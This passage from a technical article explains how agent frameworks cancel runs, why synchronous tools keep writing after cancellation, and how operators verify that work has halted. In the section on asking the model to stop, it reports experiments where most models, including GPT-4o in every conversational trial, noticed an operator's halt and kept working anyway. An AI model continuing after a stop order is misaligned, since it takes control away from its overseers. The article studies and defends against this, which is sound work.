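| Stop after the current turn | Nothing from that turn | Everything in the turn, including tool calls that have not started yet |
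| Pause for approval | Nothing, although some code may run twice on resuming | Work that the agent started elsewhere before the pause |
| Cancel and roll back | The run's saved state, and sometimes its record | The same as for "cancel now" |

Cancelling immediately is the right choice for the record update because each second of delay affects 50 more records. However, the function may then never return its count.

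Stopping after the turn leaves a conversation history in which every tool call has a result. In these libraries a turn is usually one model response plus its tool calls, so it is shorter than a turn in a coding agent. But if the user presses stop while the model is still writing the request for the record update, the model finishes the request and the function still runs, correcting all 10,000 records. This mode therefore suits agents that only read data.

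A pause works only where the developer has placed one. It could have delayed the update until a person had reviewed a sample of the corrections, but the user can't pause a function that is already running. A pause also has no effect on the report the other company's agent is drafting.

Rolling back restores the library's own saved state but not the customer database, so the 3,000 changed records stay changed. Agno's *Cancelling a Run* states that cancelling a run does not roll back its external side effects.

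### Why an asynchronous tool stops and a synchronous one doesn't

Most Python agent libraries run on an event loop, a single thread that switches between many pieces of work. A piece of work gives up the thread only where its code has the word `await`. This program cancels a tool after 60 seconds and then looks at the record count again 160 seconds later:

```python
import asyncio, time

written = 0

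async def correct_async():
    global written
    for _ in range(10_000):
        await asyncio.sleep(0.02)   # stands for one database write
        written += 1

def correct_sync():
    global written
    for _ in range(10_000):
        time.sleep(0.02)            # the same write, without await
        written += 1

async def stop_after_60_seconds(tool):
    task = asyncio.create_task(tool)
    await asyncio.sleep(60)
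    task.cancel()
    await asyncio.wait([task])      # returns once the task has ended
    print(task.cancelled(), written)
    await asyncio.sleep(160)
    print(written)

asyncio.run(stop_after_60_seconds(correct_async()))
# For the other tool, run this line instead:
# asyncio.run(stop_after_60_seconds(asyncio.to_thread(correct_sync)))
```

| Tool | Python reports the task as cancelled | Records at that moment | Records 160 seconds later |
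|---|---|---|---|
| `correct_async` | Yes | About 3,000 | About 3,000 |
| `correct_sync` | Yes | About 3,000 | 10,000 |

`task.cancel()` makes the event loop raise a `CancelledError` inside the task, at the `await` where it is waiting. The asynchronous tool reaches an `await` before every record, so it stops within 20 milliseconds.

The synchronous tool has no `await`. `asyncio.to_thread` runs it on a separate worker thread and gives the event loop a small wrapper that waits for the thread to finish. The task is only this wrapper, so when the error ends it, Python correctly reports that the task has ended, even though the thread is still writing.

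An asynchronous tool can also keep running after it is cancelled. If it calculates for 30 seconds between two `await`s, it cannot react until the calculation ends. A bare `except:` in its code can catch the `CancelledError` and let the tool continue. If the tool is waiting for a database statement to finish, the cancellation ends the wait but not the statement, unless the database driver passes the cancellation on to the database.

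Developers can easily write a synchronous tool without noticing, because the only visible difference is `def` in place of `async def`. The OpenAI Agents SDK accepts both. Since version 0.8.0, it has run synchronous functions on worker threads with `asyncio.to_thread`, according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*. Earlier versions ran them on the event loop's thread and blocked it, so the program couldn't process a cancellation until the tool returned. The program can now process the cancellation while the tool is running, but the tool itself keeps running.

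Timeouts have the same weakness. In Pydantic AI, another Python agent library, a synchronous tool that exceeds its time limit "is not actually stopped", according to Pydantic's *Timeouts*, and its thread runs to completion. Meanwhile, the model receives the message "Timed out after N seconds" and, as after an MCP timeout, may start a second copy of the function. According to OpenAI's *Tools*, the OpenAI SDK supports time limits only for asynchronous function tools. This avoids the problem with threads, but an asynchronous tool can still leave a request running on another machine.

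A developer who has to keep a synchronous tool can give it a flag to check:

```python
stop = threading.Event()

def correct_records(records):
    for i, record in enumerate(records):
        if stop.is_set():
            return f"Stopped after {i} records"
        write(record)
```

The stop button then has to call `stop.set()` as well as cancel the run. Like a cancelled MCP tool, the function should also log the count, because the returned sentence may not reach anyone. Each run should have its own flag, because a shared flag would stop every user's update. If the developer can't change the function, perhaps because it comes from someone else's package, the program can run it in a separate process and kill that process to stop it.

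### The wait for a step boundary

Some libraries set a flag and check it at the next step boundary instead of interrupting work in progress. In Agno, the cancel function records the intent to cancel, and the run stops at its next checkpoint. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a Python library that is synchronous throughout and checks an interrupt flag during its tool-execution loops. Roman and Roman chose this design partly so that a stop would not corrupt the conversation.

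Suppose the agent corrects the records in batches of 4,500, with one tool call per step, and each step takes 90 seconds. If the user presses stop 10 seconds into a step, the library reads the flag when the step ends, so the stop takes effect 80 seconds later. By then the tool has written another 4,000 records.

| Tool and type of stop | Library treats the run as over | Tool stops | Records written after the stop |
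|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous tool, cancel now | Second 10 | Second 10 | 1 at most |
| Synchronous tool, cancel now | Second 10 | Second 90 | 4,000 |
| Either tool, flag checked between steps | Second 90 | Second 90 | 4,000 |

The runs in the last two rows do the same damage, but in the middle row the user wrongly believes for 80 seconds that the work is over. A slow stop is easier to tolerate if it correctly reports when the work ends.

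The wait is never longer than the step, and if all steps have the same length, it averages half a step. When step lengths vary, the average wait is longer than half the average step, because a stop is more likely to land in a long step. For example, a run with nine 10-second steps and one 90-second step lasts 180 seconds. A stop at a random moment has an even chance of landing in the long step, where the average wait is 45 seconds, or in a short one, where it is 5 seconds. The overall average wait is 25 seconds, although the average step lasts only 18.

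A run stops sooner after a cancellation request if the library checks for cancellation more often. The TypeScript edition of Strands Agents checks between the pieces of a streamed model response and before each tool starts, according to Strands Agents' *v1.0.0-rc.3* (2026), so cancelling can end a long response partway through. A tool that is already running still completes unless its own code checks the cancellation signal.

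A program can ask Eino, an agent library for the Go language, to cancel a run at the next safe point, and to cancel immediately if that point doesn't come within a set time. Immediate cancellation also terminates nested subagents, according to CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*. With a 5-second limit, Eino would stop waiting at second 15 of the 90-second step. Whether the tool then stops depends on its code, as it does in Python.

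### LangGraph

LangGraph reached version 1.2.24 on 20 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026). LangGraph offers more ways to stop a run than the other libraries covered here, and two of them are called "interrupt".

| | Cancel with `interrupt` | Cancel with `rollback` | Pause with `interrupt()` | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the stop comes from | A program outside the run | A program outside the run | The graph's own code | A program outside the run |
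| When it takes effect | When the server stops the worker | When the server stops the worker | When the code reaches the call | At the next step boundary |
| Saved state | Stays, up to the last completed step | Goes back to what it was before the run | Stays | Stays |
| Can the run continue? | Yes, from a saved checkpoint | No | Yes, once somebody answers | Yes, from a saved checkpoint |

#### Cancelling

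LangSmith Deployment, LangChain's server for hosting agents, offers two kinds of cancellation. A program specifies a run, and the server stops the worker executing it. The default, `interrupt`, marks the run "interrupted" and deletes nothing. LangChain's *How to cancel a run* describes it as the choice for debugging, auditing or resuming.

The `rollback` action deletes the run's record and all its checkpoints, which are copies of the graph's state that LangGraph saves during the run. LangChain recommends it for discarding a run "and its effects", but it removes only the effects inside LangGraph. It would also delete the history that might have shown which tool call changed the 3,000 records and with what arguments. An agent that changes anything outside itself should use `interrupt`.

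Either request normally returns as soon as the server has recorded it, so a program that looks up the run straight afterwards may find it still "pending" or "running". With `wait=True`, the request returns only when the server has fully cancelled the run. That reply confirms more than A2A's or MCP's, but it doesn't cover work that a tool may have handed to another service before the worker stopped, because that service isn't part of the run.

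The server also has the cancel-all operation that A2A lacks, which can cancel every run with a given status in the whole deployment with one request. Using it to stop one user's record update would also stop all other users' runs with that status, so it is better to pass a list of run IDs. The Python client supports both methods, but JavaScript programs must call the server directly over HTTP because the JavaScript client supports neither.

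A run can also end without anybody pressing stop:

- **Lost connections.** If the program starts a run with `on_disconnect="cancel"`, the server cancels the run when the client disconnects. MCP treats every disconnect this way over HTTP, whereas LangGraph's developers opt in.
- **Second messages.** When a user sends a new message during a run, the server can queue it, reject it, interrupt the current run or roll that run back. A developer who picks rollback allows a user's afterthought to delete the record of what the agent had been doing.

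A program that uses LangGraph without the server has no run ID to cancel. The LangChain forum thread *Cancel graph run* suggests wrapping the graph's asynchronous call in an `asyncio` task and cancelling the task, as in the code above. The difference between the two kinds of tool then applies.

#### Pausing

According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, a call to `interrupt()` can pass a value to the caller, such as corrections for a person to check. To continue, the program calls the graph again with the same thread ID, and `interrupt()` returns the person's answer. LangChain warns that the interrupted step then restarts from the beginning, so any sample that the agent corrects before the pause belongs in a separate step.

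Resuming a cancelled run has a similar problem, because the last checkpoint dates from the last completed step. If the user cancelled partway through a batch of 4,500 records, the saved state would not show which records the batch had already changed, and the agent would start the batch again from the first record.

#### Draining

LangGraph 1.2 added a fourth kind of stop, called draining, which a developer requests through a `RunControl` object. The request sets a flag, and the run ends at the next boundary between supersteps, the rounds in which a graph runs its steps. LangChain intends draining for servers that are about to shut down. The program catches SIGTERM, requests a drain and resumes the run later from its checkpoint. Each run needs a new `RunControl`, because one that has received a drain request stays drained.

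This works if the step is shorter than the time allowed between SIGTERM and SIGKILL. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running server programs, sends SIGKILL 30 seconds after SIGTERM by default. If SIGTERM arrives at second 10 of the 90-second step, SIGKILL arrives at second 40, after the agent has corrected 2,000 records but before the next checkpoint. When the agent resumes, it corrects those 2,000 records again. The developer can avoid this by extending the 30-second limit or shortening the steps.

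### The OpenAI Agents SDK

A program can cancel a run in this SDK if it is streaming the run's events. OpenAI's *ストリーミング*, the Japanese edition of the SDK's streaming guide, describes two modes. `cancel()` stops the run immediately, and `cancel(mode="after_turn")` lets the current turn finish first.

According to the SDK source code in *Results*, a copy of OpenAI's reference page, the immediate mode cancels the run's `asyncio` tasks and clears its queues. The after-turn mode only stores the word "after_turn", which the agent loop reads later. Before it does, the model finishes its response and the SDK executes any pending tool calls. If the user pressed stop a moment before the update began, those calls would still correct all 10,000 records.

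`cancel()` returns nothing, so a program has to look elsewhere for evidence, and two of the obvious places are misleading:

- **`is_complete`.** The reference defines this value as whether the agent has finished running. An immediate cancellation sets it to true at once, before the cancelled tasks have had a chance to end.
- **`run_loop_exception`.** This value is empty if the run succeeded, if it was cancelled and if it is still going.

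The end of the event stream is better evidence. OpenAI's *Running agents* advises developers to wait for it before treating a run as settled, and the code supports this advice because the SDK waits for the run's main task before closing the stream. However, a synchronous tool runs in a worker thread, which is not a task, so the stream can end while the tool is still writing.

The stream also ends when the run pauses for approval. A developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the SDK then stops before calling it and lists the call under `interruptions`. The program saves the run's state, approves or rejects the call, and resumes the run. If the program instead treats the pause as a finished run and sends a new user message, it starts another turn before the previous one is finished. The program should also resume from the saved state to continue a turn that was cancelled partway through.

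Stopping a run in the library may not stop the model's own computation. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* describes an API operation that cancels a response by its ID, but only if the caller created the response in background mode. For an ordinary response, the client can only close the connection. Pydantic warns that cancelling a stream in its library requests a shutdown, but whether generation stops depends on the provider's software.

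### AutoGen, Semantic Kernel and CrewAI

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) surveys how agent frameworks stop work, using official documentation and released code. The table condenses its entries for five libraries. LangChain's and OpenAI's pages support the entries for LangGraph and the OpenAI SDK, and also describe the differences between modes covered above.

| Library | How to stop a run | What happens to work under way | How to go back |
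|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.16 | Cancel one run or many | The worker stops; a tool call may already have started | Restore saved state, or replay every later step |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | Cancel a streamed run, now or after the turn | Asynchronous tools stop at their next `await`; synchronous tools continue | Restore the run's state or the session history |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Cancellation token; end conditions; stop the runtime | Asynchronous tools stop and code executors die; synchronous tools and the current message finish | Load saved state |
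| Semantic Kernel 1.45.0 | Cancel an orchestration (experimental); stop the runtime | Agents that already have messages continue; the current message finishes | Restore a snapshot |
| CrewAI 1.15.28 | No stop or cancel; only time and iteration limits | (no way to cancel it) | Load a checkpoint, or replay every later task |

AutoGen, which comes from Microsoft, as does Semantic Kernel, passes a cancellation token to each run. When an agent runs generated code, AutoGen can also kill the process that executes it. If the company's agent had written its own correction script, as the coding agent did, AutoGen could have ended the script by force, but it could not have done so if the same loop had been written as a synchronous tool.

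In Semantic Kernel, an orchestration is a group of agents that exchange messages. Cancelling it does not recall messages already sent. If the planning agent has just told three others to correct a third of the records each, all three may carry on. Both libraries let a developer install a handler that drops messages before delivery. The stop button could turn on such a handler to keep new work from reaching other agents while they finish handling the current messages.

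Microsoft introduced a successor to both libraries, Microsoft Agent Framework, in October 2025. Zhan and colleagues did not include it, so a team that moves to it can't assume that its stops behave like those in either row. The quickest check is to give it a synchronous tool that counts to 10,000, cancel the run partway through and see whether the counting continues.

CrewAI, a library for teams of agents with assigned roles, has no cancel operation, but a developer can build a partial one. CrewAI runs a hook before each tool call, and the hook can block the call. A hook that checks a stop flag would therefore block every tool call after the one in progress. The developer has to write the hook carefully, because some errors inside it let the call go ahead. The only way to stop the call in progress is to kill the program.

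Going back to an earlier point is risky in all five frameworks because it replays every later step or task and repeats its side effects. Replaying from before the record update runs the update again. Zhan and colleagues also found that none of the frameworks traces who has already used a bad output, so cancelling the update would not warn the report agent that it is reading damaged records.

### Asking the model to stop

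Every mechanism so far acts on the program around the model. A developer could instead send the model a message telling it to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measures how often that works.

The experiments used the Recuse Signal, a message format for a line of text that a server can send to tell an agent that the operation has been halted. The message also tells the agent to issue no further commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator. An agent that follows the format must not continue just because its task is unfinished.

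In one experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini checked the health of a server over a remote connection. They used a single tool, which ran commands, to look up disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes before writing a summary. The halt came after the agent's first or second command, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. Each combination of model, timing and place had five trials, for a total of 40.

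| Where the halt appeared | Agents that mentioned it | Agents that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| In the command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| In the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The agents ran about 2.5 more commands after the halt, roughly the rest of the job. When the halt was in the conversation, they finished the check and wrote the summary before mentioning that somebody had asked them to stop.

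The first row may reflect a useful safeguard. Text in a tool's output can come from anyone, including an attacker, and a model that ignores commands there is harder to hijack. But this does not explain the second row, where every agent noticed the message and none obeyed it.

The result also does not hold for every model. Munirathinam repeated the experiment with the halt in the command's output and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Without a halt, Gemini completed the whole check in all 10 trials, so it was not just finishing early. Timing also matters, possibly because an agent that has not started has no work to leave unfinished. When the server asked agents to withdraw before they had begun, four models, including both of OpenAI's, did so in 66 of 80 trials. This comparison is rough because the two sets of trials used different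 tasks.

#### Ending the loop instead

A later test compared the request with a check in the agent loop that read every tool result and ended the loop as soon as it found a halt line. Six models worked on a simulated task: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model had 20 trials with the check, 20 in which it saw the halt but there was no check, and 10 with no halt.

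| | Runs that stopped | Tool calls after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Model only asked | 28 of 120 | 195 |
| Check in the loop | 120 of 120 | 0 |

Gemini accounts for 20 of the 28. The other five models stopped in 8 of their 100 trials.

Once the check finds the line, the program doesn't call the model again, so the 120 would be the same for a model that always obeyed or never did. Munirathinam describes the rate as true "by construction". The trials tested the software, specifically whether the check recognized the line in six models' real tool-calling, including responses with several calls at once, and whether it ever stopped a run by mistake. It did not stop any of the 60 runs without a halt.

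A stop button doesn't need the halt line, because the program already knows that the user pressed it. The loop can read a flag before every model call and every tool call:

```python
while not stop.is_set():
    reply = await call_model(messages)
    messages.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        break
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if stop.is_set():
            result = "Not started: the user stopped the run"
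        else:
            result = await run_tool(call)
        messages.append(tool_result(call, result))
```

The calls that the loop skips still get a result, so the conversation remains valid if the user continues it later.

This loop has the same delay as any other check between steps. So does Munirathinam's check, because it reads tool results and has to wait for one to arrive. Ending the loop guarantees that the model starts nothing new, but a tool that is already running has to be stopped separately. The developer can then ask the model to summarize what it changed, as long as that call gives the model no tools.

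#### What the rates mean for a current model

OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and newer models have long since replaced most of those in the tests. The 0 of 40 result applies to only two of the tested models. When Munirathinam changed the model on the same task, the rate went from zero to 80%, so there is no reason to expect a newer model to match either figure. Claude Sonnet 5, the latest model in the comparison, was among the five that rarely stopped, which shows that newer models do not necessarily stop more reliably.

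A company that wants to know how often its own model obeys a halt message has to measure this on its own task, with the message its users would send. Twenty trials are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the model stopped in all 20, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 100%, so the model could still be ignoring one halt message in six.

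## Checking that the work has halted

After pressing stop, a user may get a reply, an error or nothing. None of these proves that the work has halted.

| Evidence | What it proves | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | Nothing about the work | The request never arrived, or the tool is still running |
| Empty acknowledgment | The receiver got the request | The receiver will not act on it, or the work had already finished |
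| Error | The receiver refused or closed the request | The work is still running or has already finished |
| "Cancelled" status | A record of the work has changed | The worker has not reached its next check |
| Process exit | That process will do nothing more | Its child processes are running, or another machine has accepted its requests |
| Records of the system being changed | Which changes had taken effect when somebody looked | More changes are queued, or the work changed other systems too |

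Only the last two rows directly concern whether work has halted, and work can continue even after a process exits. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the agent's access token and detects that the local process has exited. But a queue has already accepted a message from that process, so a remote worker can still finish the job.

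A single query of the destination's records can't confirm that the work has halted, because it shows only one moment. If the record-update tool saves each batch of 500 in one transaction, the number of corrected records rises once every 10 seconds. Two counts taken 5 seconds apart can match while the tool is still running, so the counts have to be further apart than the longest gap between writes. Even widely spaced counts can't rule out an email scheduled for tomorrow morning, so the operator has to remove the agent's ability to send it.

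### The procedure

An operator who needs to know that work has halted can take these steps in order:

1. Block new tool calls and delegations. Otherwise the agent loop can start new work while the operator is cancelling the old. Save every task ID before ending the program, which may hold the only copy.
2. Cancel every task whose ID is known, including paused ones. A2A has no operation that cancels them all, so the operator may first have to list the tasks on each server.
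3. Wait for terminal states, up to a deadline. A tool that stops cooperatively can finish its current write and report a count, which a killed tool cannot do. The deadline should be a little longer than the longest interval between the tool's checks.
4. Kill any local processes that are still running, along with the child processes they would otherwise orphan.
5. Revoke the credentials that the work was using. This can stop work for which nobody has an ID, such as a job that a remote agent put in a queue.
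6. Compare the destination's records with the agent's log. After step 5 the records should no longer be changing, so the comparison will stay valid.
7. Repair or reverse what the agent did. If the repair starts earlier, a leftover process may overwrite it.

If a task has not reached a terminal state by the deadline, its outcome is unknown. Zhu and Wang propose a shutdown protocol with three possible results: no further effect can occur under the withdrawn authority, an effect is still possible, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. The protocol never counts a timeout as success. A stop button could follow the same rule and display "not confirmed" if the deadline passes before the task reaches a terminal state.

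An operator has good reason to change the order when the damage is happening quickly. The record update damages another 50 records every second, so an operator who can withdraw the tool server's write access within a few seconds should do that first. The tool then fails partway through a batch, and the database undoes the unfinished transaction. Waiting is safer for a bank transfer already under way.

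Revoking credentials too broadly can also stop the client from cancelling the report and reading its status, so the operator should revoke the client's credentials last. An AI specialist in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* recommends giving each agent its own key. The operator can then revoke one agent's key at the provider without disabling the others.

Work may continue even after a key is revoked. Changing a database password does not usually close open connections, so an administrator has to end those sessions separately. Zhu and Wang add that an agent may have used the original token to obtain others, and that a service may no longer check the token for work it accepted before the revocation.

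The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice covers emergencies in which stopping the agent's processes is not enough, and the operator may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports. Cutting those links prevents the agent loop from choosing another step, but it would not stop the record update, because a tool call that has already started doesn't need the model.

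### Applying it to the record update

Suppose the update began at 10:00:00 as an ordinary MCP request, and the tool checks for cancellation after every 500 records. The remote agent is drafting its report in 12-second model calls. The user presses stop at 10:01:00, and the operator sets a 30-second deadline.

| Time | Action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01:00 | The loop stops starting work. The client closes the update's stream and sends `CancelTask` for the report | Nothing about the update; "working" for the report |
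| 10:01:12 | The client polls the report | "Canceled" |
| 10:01:30 | The operator ends the agent program and withdraws the tool server's write access | The program exits |
| 10:01:35 | The operator counts the corrected records | 3,500, the last at 10:01:10 |
| 10:01:50 | The operator counts again | 3,500 |

The update has no task status to poll, so the database is the only place to check what happened to it. The two counts are 15 seconds apart, longer than the 10 seconds a batch takes. Together with the withdrawn write access, they are good evidence that the update has halted.

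The agent's log would have given the wrong number. The last progress message showed 3,000 records, but the tool had started another batch before the cancellation reached it. That batch succeeded, but the client didn't receive the result because it had already closed the stream. Anyone who used the log to plan the repair would leave 500 customers with wrong data.

The count is easy to get if the database keeps its own history of changes and labels each one with the job that made it:

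```sql
SELECT count(*), max(changed_at)
FROM customer_changes
WHERE job_id = 'fix-2026-12-01';
```

Without such a history, the operator has to compare the customer table with a backup, which also shows every legitimate change made since. A developer who lets an agent change data should therefore set up the history beforehand.

The comparison between the database and the agent's log should run in both directions. A database change with no log entry may come from a late write or an untracked process. A log entry with no matching change may record a write that failed or is still queued.

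The history also contains the old values, so the operator can restore them. The repair should change a record only if it still contains the faulty value. If a customer corrected a phone number at 10:20, restoring the old number would erase that correction.

Other side effects are harder to reverse. Nobody can recall an email from every inbox, so the company can only send a correction. Gulf News advises checking whether a payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. The report also needs checking if the remote agent read any of the 3,500 records after the update changed them.

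### Idempotency keys

A repair can itself fail partway. Suppose the faulty update took 20 loyalty points from each customer, and the repair program adds them back. The database adds the points for customer 812, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. The repair program cannot distinguish this from a write that never happened. If it tries again, the customer gets 40 points instead of 20.

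An idempotency key prevents this. It is a label that the sender attaches to a change and uses again whenever it retries the same change. The destination remembers which keys it has seen:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO applied_changes (key) VALUES ('repair-1:customer-812');
UPDATE customers SET points = points + 20 WHERE id = 812;
COMMIT;
```

The `key` column accepts each value only once. When the program retries, the `INSERT` fails and the program rolls the transaction back, so the customer keeps the 20 points from the first attempt. Both statements belong to one transaction, so the database either saves the key and adds the points or does neither.

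Some changes, such as setting a phone number to a particular value, are safe to repeat without a key, because doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Adding points, sending an email and making a payment are not safe to repeat without one.

The key has to stay the same across retries and differ between changes. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, compares three ways to choose one:

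| Key | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A name for the change | `refund:order-5521` | The developer has to choose a good name for every kind of change |
| A hash of the tool's arguments | A code computed from "order 5521, 40 euros" | Any difference in the arguments produces a new key |
| The framework's ID for the tool call | `call_07` | Some frameworks may issue a new ID when they rerun a step |

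A name is the safest choice for an agent, because if the model rewrites a tool call after an error, it may word an argument differently, and the hash will no longer match.

A key must stay the same across all attempts at a change, or it gives no protection. Different changes also need different keys, because the destination treats a second change with the same key as a duplicate and refuses it. For example, once the developer has fixed the correction rule, the new update needs new keys, because with the old ones the database would skip the 3,500 customers that the faulty update had reached.

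### Refusing side effects that arrive late

Idempotency keys stop a change from happening twice, but a cancelled tool can still make the change once. Khan tested current frameworks for this with small programs that cancelled a run while a tool was working and recorded whether the tool's side effect occurred afterwards.

Khan's study covered five Python frameworks: LangGraph 1.2.7, LlamaIndex Workflows, the OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7, CrewAI 1.15.1 and Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0. In all five, a tool on a worker thread completed its side effect after the cancellation had reached the caller. Asynchronous tools stopped in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph's JavaScript edition, even an asynchronous tool kept running.

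Khan then built SOUNDGATE, a separate program that a tool has to ask for permission immediately before each side effect. The tool sends the ID of its run and an idempotency key, and SOUNDGATE checks them in this order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this key for this run, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
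4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the tool goes ahead.

A tool that ignores its cancellation token can keep running, but it can no longer change anything that requires permission. With SOUNDGATE in place, none of the late side effects from the earlier tests occurred in any of the six frameworks.

How many records the update writes depends on where the developer puts the request for permission. If the tool asks before each batch of 500, SOUNDGATE refuses the eighth batch and the tool writes 3,500 records, even if it never checks for cancellation. If the agent loop asks once before calling the tool, SOUNDGATE releases the whole job at 10:00:00 and the tool writes all 10,000. A customer of someone else's MCP server can only ask before the call, because they can't add a request between batches inside the server.

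In a test on 20 benchmark tasks, SOUNDGATE released all 20 legitimate writes, with a median time of 1.1 milliseconds per write. Asking before each of the 10,000 records would therefore add about 11 seconds to the 200-second job. That is a reasonable delay for limiting the damage after a stop to about one record.

The protection covers only tools that request permission from SOUNDGATE, so Khan also configured Linux to block a tool's network connections to anything else. If a developer forgets to add the request to a tool, the tool's connection fails with an error that somebody is likely to notice. Writes to shared files need a separate restriction. When SOUNDGATE is down, tools must treat permission as refused, which pauses every change that requires it.

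SOUNDGATE also cannot undo an action it has released. It records the release before the tool acts, so if the tool crashes in between, the change never happens and SOUNDGATE rejects a retry with the same key. This avoids duplicates but occasionally leaves a change missing, which the operator can find only by checking the destination. Repairing it takes a new run ID as well as a new key, since SOUNDGATE rejects everything from the cancelled run.

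Khan found a related gap in approval pauses. In all five frameworks that can pause before an action, the pause stopped only its own branch, and a side effect in a parallel branch still went ahead while the person was deciding. Four live models triggered this in 215 of 1,200 runs, and in none with SOUNDGATE. The tasks were likely to provoke the problem. On an independent benchmark, the models mostly made their changes one at a time, so the problem is probably rarer in everyday use.

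### When other agents have already used the bad output

The report agent could still use the wrong records after every process that was correcting records had stopped. Zhan and colleagues, who surveyed the stop controls in agent frameworks, also ran experiments on this problem, comparing those controls with Airlock, their program for containing faults in groups of agents.

The main experiments used seven workflows, each with seven agents on three sites. Simple programs with fixed instructions replaced language models, so every control was tested on the same work. In each run, one agent produced a faulty output, such as a wrong value or an outdated setting. An alert then identified the source, either about a second later or after other agents had started reading the output. The researchers applied one control and checked the records at each destination for faulty actions that took effect after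 the alert.

They also measured how much healthy work survived, not counting work an agent had to redo. The LangGraph tests used three of the seven workflows.

| Control | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work at risk that survived (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
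| LangGraph: roll back and run again | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: pause everything affected | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The experiment measures how far faulty data had spread, so the figure of 12 in 42 is not evidence that A2A agents were slow to stop. Every later faulty action came from another agent that had read the bad output before the alert, so even cancelling the source instantly would not have prevented these actions.

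LangGraph's rollback returned to a checkpoint from before the fault and ran the later steps again. The healthy work eventually finished, but LangGraph reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. If those actions had been payments without idempotency keys, the rollback would have made 25 duplicate payments.

Airlock records which agent read which output. After an alert, it uses that record to trace the affected agents, then either pauses all of them or blocks only the actions that could do harm. In matched runs, blocking only those actions preserved 2.9 percentage points more work than pausing every affected agent. That difference is smaller than the gap between the two modes' medians and could be due to chance.

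In the running example, Airlock would detect that the report agent had read damaged records and would hold its email to the sales team. This would work only if the other company's agent also ran under Airlock, which tracks only the messages and actions that pass through it. Companies that use A2A because their systems are separate will rarely have this setup. They can still keep a list of who received which data and use it to decide which other tasks to cancel.

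Airlock also worked less well with larger groups of agents. With 63, its central program fell so far behind in reading the logs that it could not confirm containment in any of 22 runs, and faulty actions took effect in 21 of them. Airlock did report these outcomes as indeterminate.

In a separate test, language models controlled real lamps in 161 runs. Zhan and colleagues then checked Airlock's log against the history kept by the home-automation software. All 1,870 lamp changes matched a logged command, and none of the 704 commands that Airlock had held reached a lamp.

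### Whether protocols should require a report

Neither MCP nor A2A requires a server to report what it has stopped, what is still running and what it has already done. Such a report would make most of this checking easier.

The argument for best-effort cancellation is that a receiver should guarantee only what it can do. Zhu and Wang consider cooperative cancellation necessary for remote work that another provider has accepted or that has passed a point of no return. MCP's history supports their view, since the 2025 version required a "cancelled" status that could be false.

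*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion article about defence systems, imagines a logistics operator who suspends an agent's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The article argues that accountable people must be able to stop such actions within the time the mission requires, and that independent records should confirm the result, so an acknowledgment alone would not meet its standard.

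A required report could satisfy part of this demand without forcing a server to promise that it will stop. For the cancelled report in the example, it might look like this:

```jsonc
// Hypothetical: neither MCP nor A2A defines this message
{ "taskId": "report-7f3a",
  "stopped":    ["Drafting, after section 6"],
  "continuing": ["Charts, delegated to another agent"],
  "done":       ["Sections 1 to 6 saved", "Draft emailed to one reviewer"],
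  "unknown":    [] }
```

Without the `unknown` field, a server that couldn't account for everything might guess. The message also reveals little about how the agent works, so A2A agents could send it and remain opaque, as they are meant to be. But the company that runs the agent would write the message, which could be as wrong as a premature "cancelled" status. The operator could use it to decide where to look, but would still need to check the destination's records.

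Anduril's *CancelTask*, an operation in the US defence company's task interface, is already a partial example. If a task has not yet gone to an agent, the system cancels it at once. Otherwise the agent decides whether it can stop. If it can, it must set the task's status to `STATUS_DONE_NOT_OK`. If it can't, it must attach the error code `ERROR_CODE_REJECTED` and a message explaining why.

Under A2A, by contrast, a server may return `TaskNotCancelableError` without explanation. A required reason would help the user in the example decide what to do next. The user might try again in a few seconds if the reason were "saving section 6", or cut off the agent's access to the customer data if it were "this agent does not support cancellation". Anduril also lets the caller set a delivery deadline for the cancellation request, because the original task's deadline has usually passed by then. But Anduril's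 interface doesn't require the agent to list what it has already done, so it would not have revealed the email to the reviewer.

Zhu and Wang go much further and propose a certificate that no new effect can occur under a withdrawn authority. Each provider first installs a fence, a check that rejects anything still arriving under the old authority, and then accounts for everything it accepted earlier. The providers also have to match the messages they sent with those they received, because a job in transit between two providers is in neither one's queue, and both could truthfully report that nothing was waiting.

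The certificate does not apply to work that has separate permission to continue. If two departments share an agent and one withdraws its authority, the agent can keep working for the other.

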